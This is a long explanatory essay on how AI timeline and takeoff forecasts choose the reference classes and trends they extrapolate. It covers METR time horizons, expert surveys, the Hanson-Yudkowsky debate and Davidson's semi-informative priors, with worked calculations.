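# How forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff choose the past cases they reason from

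## What these forecasts predict and where an analogue enters them

Forecasts of AI timelines estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the work of a software engineer or a scientist. Forecasts of AI takeoff estimate how long AI will then need to reach a much higher level. Academics, forecasting groups, AI companies and independent writers publish both kinds. Most of these forecasts centre on AI taking over the research that improves AI, which has not happened yet, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its date or speed. Forecasters instead take their numbers from another field, called a reference domain. They might use the computing power of the brain, scores on coding tests, or the decades that factories needed to adopt electricity. Switching reference domains can move a forecast by years or decades.

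A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a given level of ability, and a takeoff forecast predicts how quickly it will improve after that. Two people may both expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2030, but one may expect it to far surpass them within months and the other not until the 2040s. Takeoff has been studied less. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project surveyed the methods in use and sorted most past work on takeoff into rough qualitative arguments and a few models of AI improving its own software.

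A takeoff of months is conceivable because of a feedback loop in AI R&D, the research and engineering by which companies improve AI systems. At present people choose the experiments and judge the results, with AI helping. If AI did all of it, each improvement would produce a better researcher that could find the next improvement sooner, and a company could add researchers by running more copies on its chips instead of hiring. The loop may also die out, since ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites economic models in which the loop produces many years of progress at the current rate within months. The same mechanism prompted a survey wave in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Many models therefore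 treat the automation of AI R&D as the end of the timeline and the start of the takeoff.

A forecaster can expect AI capability to advance quickly and GDP to change little without contradiction, because an AI that could do an accountant's job affects the economy only after employers buy it, trust it and reorganise the office around it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Like most forecasters, he had also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, describes a survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues put three scenarios of AI progress to economists, AI specialists, superforecasters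 and the public. Even in the rapid scenario, only the AI specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year.

### The units

Four quantities recur in nearly all the models.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI, multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. If a company trains with ten times as much computation as last year, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

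METR measures an AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. Ordinary tests are a poor basis for a long trend because AI soon gets nearly everything right, and scores on the harder test that replaces the old one can't be compared with earlier scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR instead pooled three sets of tasks, from one-second snippets of software work to research problems for which experts are given eight hours, and ranked them by how long a human expert takes. On that scale, Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at four minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 12 hours, though METR's confidence interval for the latter runs from 5 to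 66 hours.

The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold in a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, which means doubling about every three and a half months.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 2, a year's worth of research takes six months. People often confuse it with a productivity gain, but the difference is large. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code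 per day as in 2021–2024. Yet according to METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had been rising since October 2025 at only 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR credits AI with most of that speedup but not all of it, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's share amounts to a multiplier of 1.7.

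Research output does not rise in proportion to the amount of code written, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, if the code is as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Outsiders cannot settle much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

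### Where a borrowed number gets in

At bottom most timeline models divide a distance by a speed. Take an invented case. In January 2027 the best AI has a time horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster decides that AI R&D will be automated when the horizon reaches 2,048 hours, about one working year. That is 128 times as long, or seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the speed is three doublings a year:

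time = distance / speed = 7 / 3 ≈ 2.3 years, or 28 months

The date is May 2029. It looks like a measurement, but the forecaster could have taken each of the numbers from somewhere else.

The forecast date depends on what the forecaster counts as progress. If she requires 80% success instead of 50%, the same AI might manage only two-hour tasks, the distance becomes ten doublings, and the date slips to May 2030. Measurement error can also move the date, since the two ends of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 are nearly four doublings apart, or 15 months at this speed. The forecaster could measure revenue instead of coding tasks. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, starting from about $20 billion a year in revenue at the leading AI companies and growth of 4.1 times a year. Revenue then reaches $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The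 group acknowledges a weakness in this method, which is that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but gives it some weight on the grounds that AI could in principle do everything.

That objection is about the shape of the trend. The invented forecast assumes that every doubling takes four months, as the last one did. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings need 21 months and the date is October 2028. If each takes 10% longer, they need 38 months and the date is March 2030. Past data help a little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI traces to reasoning models. But fitting a curve to the last few years cannot settle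 whether the next few will look like the steady doublings of computer chips or like an industry running out of customers, so the forecaster has to borrow that assumption from a past case.

The finish line is even less certain, because nobody knows how long a task an AI must manage before a company can do without its human researchers. If it is 128 hours, about three working weeks, the invented date is January 2028. If it is 65,536 hours, most of a working lifetime, the date is January 2031. Real forecasters change this number too. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement for automating a company's coding from a horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months a doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August the same three forecasters conceded in *Q2.5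 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Older forecasts used the human brain as the finish line, predicting that AI would arrive when computers could match the brain's operations per second. Hans Moravec, who pioneered this approach, predicted 2010 when he wrote in 1988 and 2040 when he wrote in 1999.

The last element is the bottleneck, the part of the research that AI cannot speed up. The calculation so far leaves out AI's help with the research. Suppose AI makes the researchers' own work ten times faster, but half of the project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited stock of chips. The waiting time stays the same and the other half shrinks to a twentieth of the original project time, so the progress multiplier is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and the date moves from May 2029 to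 April 2028. If waiting takes up nine tenths of the time, the multiplier is only 1.1 and the date is February 2029. The true share for a fully automated laboratory is unknown, so forecasters use estimates from other industries. METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR saw no convincing evidence of any that would slow progress within 12 months, and that METR added that its view had changed during the work and that it may have missed some.

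Takeoff forecasts use the same calculation, except that the speed depends on how far the AI has already come. Small differences in the trend's shape or in the bottleneck therefore compound.

### The present spread

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record at predicting geopolitical events). It asked them how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and, if that happens, in which year.

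The definition is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post words the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

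The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. People who quote "2050" tend to leave out the condition. Multiplying the experts' medians together, which is a rough method, gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

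The panel's shorter-range answers are a reason to be careful with the long-range ones. The experts' median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028 and the public's 2037. When the survey opened, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate were 1.5 hours. Even at the old pace of a doubling every seven months, that would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in September 2027. The median expert was either expecting a sharp slowdown or not reasoning from this trend. The experts' median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR recorded 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. None of this refutes the 2050 forecast, since completing coding tasks is a long way from doing every office job at a competitive price, but it does show that the panel's forecasts were too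 slow on the one measure anyone can check.

The panel also rated AI's impact on a scale of past technologies, which is a direct form of reasoning by analogue. For 2040, experts gave a 35% chance to an impact comparable to that of electricity, 24% to one comparable to agriculture and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans. Among panelists who had answered the same question in summer 2025, the average rating rose, and it rose more for superforecasters than for experts.

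Other forecasters give much earlier dates, but for different milestones. *Quickly, There's No Time*, AI commentator Zvi's response to the METR investigation, is the more cautious of the two November reactions below.

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
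| Zvi, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI's own target, as The Indian Express reports it | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI: beats the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

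These rows answer different questions. A superhuman AI researcher need only be good at AI research, while the panel's AGI has to do every desk job at a tolerable price, and most of the panel has to agree that it does. Wording alone can shift a date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years but none seemed especially reliable, so their agreement on the direction of change doesn't help much.

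Still, definitions do not explain the whole gap. Top-expert-dominating AI is, if anything, a higher bar for ability than the panel's AGI, yet Lifland and his co-authors give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median expert expects AGI to be decades away. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the panel answered six months before METR's investigation appeared. The rest is disagreement about which trend to extend and how far to extend it.

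## The dispute over which past cases count

Forecasters have argued for more than twenty years over whether there is a right way to choose the past cases for a forecast about AI. They took their vocabulary from the psychology of planning, and much of it goes back to one story. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. He asked his colleagues how long the rest of the work would take, and they all estimated between one and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. According to Kahneman's account in McKinsey Quarterly, Fox recalled that about 40% had failed and the rest had needed seven to ten years, although minutes earlier he had given much the same estimate as everyone else. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

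Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described the two ways of estimating in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Someone who takes the inside view starts from the plan, pictures the steps and adds up the time. Someone who takes the outside view ignores most of those details and looks at how long similar projects took. Those projects are the reference class. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people tend to take the inside view because they treat every problem as unique, and that this makes their forecasts too optimistic.

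### Where the outside view works

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who objects to using the outside view on AI, summarises two of the experiments that support the outside view in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one, people who described in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a group that only had to name a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In the other, Japanese students expected to hand in their essays ten days early but handed them in one day early. When asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it "one day before the deadline", so their own record would have given them the right forecast.

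Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far their costs or passenger numbers strayed from the forecasts, and corrects the new forecast to match. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he blames bad forecasts on optimism and on promoters who misrepresent the numbers for strategic reasons. Using a record of actual results avoids both problems. The corrections can be large. *The outside view*, a chapter on the method, puts the typical overestimate of demand for rail projects at 51%. *Looking Outside*, in strategy+business, describes a rail line called the A-Train, whose prospective investor asked for a check against past projects. Based on that record, a shortfall of 15% or more in passengers was 16 times likelier than the official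 forecast implied, and the investor declined to fund the line. The line's backers had also cited forecasts from similar projects, but offered no proof that those forecasts had been accurate.

Some evidence also comes from geopolitics. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament held by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, found in a randomised trial that a one-hour training course improved forecasters' performance. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the course covered probabilistic reasoning and common biases as well as the outside view, so the trial doesn't isolate the outside view's effect. But the project's best forecasters do start from the outside view. In an example from the book *Superforecasting*, repeated by Econlib, a forecaster guessing whether the Renzetti family owns a pet first looks up the share of American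 households that do, which is 62%, and only then considers what they know about the Renzettis.

All these cases had plenty of past examples, and hardly anyone would dispute which ones counted. Planners are also known to nearly always underestimate time and cost, but it isn't clear that AI forecasters share this bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected slower progress on coding tasks than occurred, so correcting their forecasts for optimism would have made them less accurate. Even in construction, the method is open to dispute. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues write in *Reference class forecasting* that its use has spread but that questions remain about its validity and where it applies.

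### One event, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a sixty-year-old woman will live to eighty. She smokes, runs marathons and lives in Glasgow. Sixty-year-old women, smokers, marathon runners and Glaswegians have different survival rates, and she belongs to all four groups. John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that every event belongs to indefinitely many classes. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which class's rate to use the reference class problem.

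Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps the insurer up to a point, but there may be good figures for sixty-year-old smokers and for sixty-year-old marathon runners, and almost none for people who are both. It doesn't help at all with the automation of AI research, because the narrowest class contains no past cases. A forecaster has to choose a wider class, such as inventions, software projects, industrial revolutions or failed prophecies.

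Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that a forecast needs a reference class even if it only expresses somebody's degree of belief. The problem arises whenever the probability of something changes with how one classifies it, and he finds a version of it in every major theory of probability he examines, including the one that treats probabilities as beliefs. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling the number a belief leaves open which objective considerations should constrain the belief. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statistical tools can keep the problem small across a large batch of predictions, though they cannot solve it for any single prediction. That is enough for an insurer with a million customers, but not for someone forecasting the automation of AI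 research, which will only happen once.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the outside view can be applied to AI, and in October 2005 he and Yudkowsky argued about it on a mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said the method needs data close to independent draws from a single distribution, like repeated throws of the same die. He thought nothing in the past resembled the arrival of AI that closely, so there was no outside view of when it would come and no good way to put a number on the date. Hanson thought this requirement was far too strict and proposed a reference class made up of all predictions of events that the predictor called unlike anything before. One could count how many came true, see how long they took, and then run a regression on other features of the predictions.

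Yudkowsky answered that whoever picks such a class already has a fair idea of what it will show. He asked why they shouldn't pick the class of predictions about technology instead, or of predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody keeps a list of events that people called unprecedented, so someone would have to decide what belongs on it, and would probably remember the successes or the failures depending on which they preferred. Kahneman's curriculum was different because the class was obvious and Fox could say what had happened to its members. Yudkowsky declined to say what makes a class obvious because he thought people would then argue their way around the criteria. He may be right, but other people can't apply his rule without knowing the criteria.

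In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in a long exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether one AI, or one small team, could improve itself so quickly that it would come to dominate the world. Hanson took Douglas Engelbart's work as the nearest precedent. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help his team make better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson argued that if runaway improvement were likely, Engelbart's team should have been a prime candidate. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights produce only limited progress, because effective tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate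 across a large community. By his count, bursts of mutual improvement among tools had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy no more than three times in history.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong list. It included farming, which in his view set too low a standard for what AI would do. He wanted to compare AI with the arrival of human brains, and he attributed their success and Engelbart's failure largely to recursion, meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. The two men disagreed about whether Engelbart was a relevant case, not about what had happened to him.

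Hanson did have a numerical forecast. He saw history as long stretches of steady growth, separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate that came with little warning. These are the figures as Yudkowsky reported them in 2010:

| Growth mode | Began | What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | Population | 230,000 years |
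| Farming | 4700 BC | Number of farmers | 860 years |
| Industry | About 1730 | The economy | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

Hanson extrapolated from past growth modes that the economy would double every one to two weeks in the next mode. At two weeks per doubling, it would be 67 million times as large after a year.

Hunters doubled about 150 times as fast as animal brains, farmers about 270 times as fast as hunters, and today's industrial economy doubles about 57 times as fast as farmers did. If the next mode shortens today's doubling time of 15 years by one of these factors, the new doubling time will be about five weeks, three weeks or three months, respectively. If the last jump is measured using industry's initial doubling time of 58 years, it was only fifteenfold, and a jump of that size from 15 years gives a doubling time of a year. Hanson's estimate of one to two weeks is shorter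 than any of these. So even with the reference class fixed, the answer depends heavily on how one reads four data points, which also measure different things.

A LessWrong contributor who wrote as "taw" put AI in a different class, "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and gave that class a success rate of 0%. On this view, how AI works hardly matters, because people have always expected a new world and it has never come. But the 0% depends on which beliefs are counted. Hanson's class consists of changes that happened, whether or not anyone expected them, while taw's consists of changes that people expected. Someone who predicted in 1750 that machines would transform the world would have been right, and her belief would count as a success in taw's class unless taw had a reason to exclude it.

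Yudkowsky called this exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion. To show how easy this is, he put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do the work of evolution, and concluded that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative". He also pointed out that whatever happens, someone will be able to name the right class afterwards. They can compare AI to the origin of life if it takes off suddenly, to farming if the whole economy accelerates, or to a failed apocalypse if nothing happens.

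He also went further than he had in 2005 by stating a condition for when the outside view is safe. There must be many past cases, and they must be as similar to the new case as they are to each other. A student who handed in her last three essays one, one and two days early will probably hand in the next one about a day early, even if she says this time is different, because the same forces are at work each time. Hanson's four growth modes do not come close to meeting this condition.

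The similarity part of the condition is not enough by itself, however. Brain growth in Cambrian animals and economic growth in Victorian Britain have so little in common that AI may well resemble either as much as they resemble each other, so Hanson's series could satisfy it. The student's record is useful because it has many results, all close together. Even in her case, applying the condition takes judgement, because somebody has to decide that this term is like the last one, though few people would argue about it.

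Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection and had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments. He saw the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. An outside view relies on surface features whose value is widely known, and an inside view relies on internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He doubted that Yudkowsky's concepts, "intelligence" and "self-improving", were grounded well enough to support his conclusions, and he wanted to see their track record. Yudkowsky asked how the discussion could continue once one side had said that its concepts were closer to the surface. He suggested listing the events without their labels and seeing how much they imply about AI. He thought that farming, listed this way, would imply very little.

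They also disagreed about which past cases to use for contact with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was to reason from past contact between peoples. The reply was that one could just as well plot how contacts have grown more peaceful as technology advanced, and conclude that aliens will be extremely peaceful. Yudkowsky thought people search for a reference class that supports what they already believe, and that calling the result an outside view hides the reasoning behind their choice. Another reader defended Hanson on a narrower point, that one can predict a certain kind of argument will turn out to be weak without refusing to hear it.

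### Ways of choosing a class

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), a review of the dispute, Luke Muehlhauser quotes the rule that Hanson prefers. Hanson argues that new concepts are very easy to invent, so forecasters should test them on familiar ground before applying them to the distant future, and should favour categories that a substantial intellectual community has already found useful on related problems. This rules out classes made up for a particular forecast. It doesn't settle which community's categories to use, since economists, computer scientists and neuroscientists all have well-tested ones that bear on AI. Hanson's own series doesn't fit the rule very well, because although economists work with growth rates every day, they don't usually use a series that begins with the brains of Cambrian animals.

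Yudkowsky's alternative, which he calls the weak inside view, is to reason through the causes and draw only loose, qualitative conclusions where the arguments all support the same one. This removes the need for a reference class, but it doesn't produce a number. He was willing to predict that some AI would eventually improve itself very rapidly, but not when. Anyone deciding whether a regulation should take effect in 2027 or 2035 will need a more specific forecast from another source.

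Muehlhauser gives an example in which causal reasoning seems to have beaten the outside view. The speed of individual processors had grown steadily for decades, through several changes of technology, so the outside view predicted continued growth. People who understood heat and power consumption could foresee trouble around 2005, and the trend broke in 2004. After readers asked whether anyone had predicted this in advance, a researcher checked the chip industry's roadmap reports for Muehlhauser and found that they had identified the physical problems early and dated them accurately. But the researcher found only warnings that speeds might stall, and no one who had said they would. The speeds projected in the reports, which were described as targets rather than predictions, stayed far too high until the 2007 edition. The engineers' good understanding of the mechanism was not enough for a confident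 forecast.

Some of the proposals are about language. Muehlhauser wanted people to say "an outside view", because "the outside view" suggests that there is only one. *Multitudinous outside views* criticizes people for continuing to use reference classes that work badly because they can't find a better one, as if having a class were an argument that the prediction is correct. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the timelines updates, asked people to stop using the term altogether. He had heard them apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a supposed bias, and simply feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. By his guess, only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the reputation that reference classes had earned in experiments. He suggested that people name the method they are actually using, and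 call a loose comparison an analogy. Yudkowsky expected that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead. Kokotajlo's proposal is useful because it makes the choice easier to see and question, but it doesn't help forecasters make that choice.

The most popular remedy is to use several classes. Muehlhauser recommends weighting each class by how relevant it seems, then cautiously adjusting the result for what is known about the case. *Combining forecasts* gives the example of predicting whether a book called *Will* would stay among the top three bestsellers. The class of all books in the previous week's top three has the most data but resembles *Will* least. Books with recent rankings like those of *Will* resemble it more, but there are only two, and one of them stayed in the top three. The suggested method is to give each class a single score out of ten for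 both its amount of data and its similarity to *Will* (the large class gets six), then use the scores as weights in an average.

For AI, combining reference classes mostly replaces the choice of a class with the choice of weights. Say a forecaster reads Hanson's series as implying a 60% chance of a new growth mode this century, and takes taw's 0% at face value. With equal weights the forecast is 30%. If Hanson's class gets nine tenths of the weight it is 54%, and if taw's does it is 6%. People who disagreed about the class will disagree about the weights for the same reasons. Where many past predictions can be checked, the weights can be based on their accuracy, as when an election forecaster gives more weight to the pollsters who did well last time. There is no such record for the automation of AI research. Combining still helps because no single extreme class can determine the forecast,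 and critics can see the weights and dispute them.

### Davidson's four classes

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) applied this remedy to the date of AGI and published every step. Davidson was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Hanson and Hájek both reviewed the report. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and has since heard only how much effort goes into the field and that AGI doesn't exist yet. He then asks what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

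He starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. To the successes and failures so far, add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and take the share of successes. From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 years of failure, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%. (By the same rule, a hundred failed prophecies of a new world would leave the next one a chance of 1 in 102, so taw's 0% is too low even if he counted correctly.)

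The trouble is that Laplace's rule gives the very first year of research a 50% chance of success and the first ten years 91%, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. If one counts months instead of years, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%, though nothing about the project has changed. Davidson's solution is to replace the 50% with a first-trial probability p, the chance one would have given the first year of research before it began. In terms of imaginary results, there is still one success but there are now 1/p − 1 failures. After n real failures,

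chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/p + n)

With p = 1/300 and 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1 in 364. It falls slightly with every further failure, and the chance of sixteen more failures in a row works out at 363/379, which leaves 4.2% for AGI by 2036. For any value of p the same steps give

chance of AGI by 2036 = 16 / (1/p + 79)

or 1.5% for p = 1/1000, 4.2% for 1/300 and 8.9% for 1/100, as in Davidson's own table. The formula also shows how little the 64 years of failure matter if p is small. With p = 1/300 they lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. So a sceptic who puts AGI by 2036 well below 5% can't lean on the failures so far. She must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

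The result therefore depends on p, which Davidson takes from four reference classes. The percentages in this table come from putting his values of p into the formula.

| Reference class | Value of p | AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Above 0.5%; 4.2% or 12% | Most |
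| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

For the scientific fields, Davidson lists 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, and he allows for this in the conservative estimate, which gives a field a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century. As a check, he counts ten transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If p were large for all of them, several should arrive within a decade, which he doesn't believe will happen. The ceiling from transformative technologies assumes that there have been two such developments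 so far. The figure for conjectures is the yearly rate at which mathematicians settle them, from data collected by the research group AI Impacts. Conjectures have the best data of the four classes, but Davidson doubts that proving one is much like building AGI.

Davidson's central value of 1/300 is the conservative estimate from the class he trusts most. The high value, 1/100, is the looser ceiling from the technologies of 2020, and it exceeds the ceiling of 1/130 that he gets from transformative technologies. The low value, 1/1000, is the low end of what he finds reasonable, between the floor of 1/3000 and his conservative estimate, and no class produces it. Davidson didn't combine the classes with a formula. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction. Varying 1/300 by that factor gives forecasts from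 1.6% to 8.9%, nearly his whole range.

A reader of Davidson's forum summary, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior ought to work for other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or drugs that extend life faster than people age. That is a fair test, and Davidson tries to meet it with his class of current technologies, though he puts very little stock in the precise numbers it gives. Another reader wanted to use a reference class of people instead of inventions, made up of those who take an interest in when AI will arrive. If the number of such people grows exponentially until AI arrives, most of them live shortly before then, so anyone asking the question now should expect AGI fairly soon.

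### What counts as a trial

So far each calendar year has counted as one attempt at AGI. Davidson also tried other ways of counting, and they change the forecast about as much as changing the class does. For example, he varies the starting date, since people tried to automate their work long before 1956 and someone could argue that the attempts began with the first societies. If the count starts in 5000 BC, the forecast for p = 1/100 drops from 8.9% to 0.22%. But technology advanced much less in a year of the Bronze Age than in a year of the 1990s, and when Davidson weights the years by their progress, the forecast rises to 5%.

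It makes more difference to count research instead of time. In this version a trial is a 1% increase in all the researcher-years that have ever gone into AI, so a field that grows faster gets through more trials in a year. To find out whether AI's growth was unusual, Davidson needed a normal rate, and he took it from American research and development as a whole, where the effective number of researchers grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used about 11%, based on the number of published papers. At that pace each year of AI research packs in as many trials as two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become about 159 and the 16 years ahead become about 40, so the forecast for p = 1/300 is

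40 / (300 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

or twice the figure for calendar years. There were more failures in the past on this count, but also more chances still to come. If the normal rate is 8.6%, which is at the high end for individual fields, the forecast is only 5.1%.

A third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson assumes that the count begins in 1956 with one dollar's worth of computation. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the largest training run, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million, so the amount of computation had grown by nearly eighteen orders of magnitude in 64 years. He expected the price to fall by another two orders of magnitude by 2036, and the cost of the largest run to reach $100 million on a cautious assumption or $100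 billion on an aggressive one. On the aggressive assumption, computation grows by more than six further orders of magnitude in 16 years, over a third of the growth in the previous 64.

Davidson still had to convert p from research into computation, and he used image recognition to do it. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled in that period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. With p = 1/300, this gives 7% on the cautious assumption about spending and 13% on the aggressive one. The figures are 13% and 22% if one doubling of research is worth only one doubling of computation, and 4.4% and 8.1% if it is worth ten. He settled on about 10%, then raised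 it to 15% after comparing the computation with that of the human brain, mainly because the comparison suggested starting the count much later than 1956.

His summary puts the ways of counting side by side:

| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

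Davidson gave each way of counting a starting weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and adjusted the weights for the failures so far. His final forecast is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high versions, which change p, the starting date and the weights together, give 1% and 18% by 2036. He says he set the weights by intuition, and changing them alone shifts the forecast a good deal. By a rough calculation from the central column, the forecast is about 11% if computing power gets 60% of the weight, researcher-years 20% and calendar years 10%, and about 5.5% if calendar years get 60% and computing power 10%.

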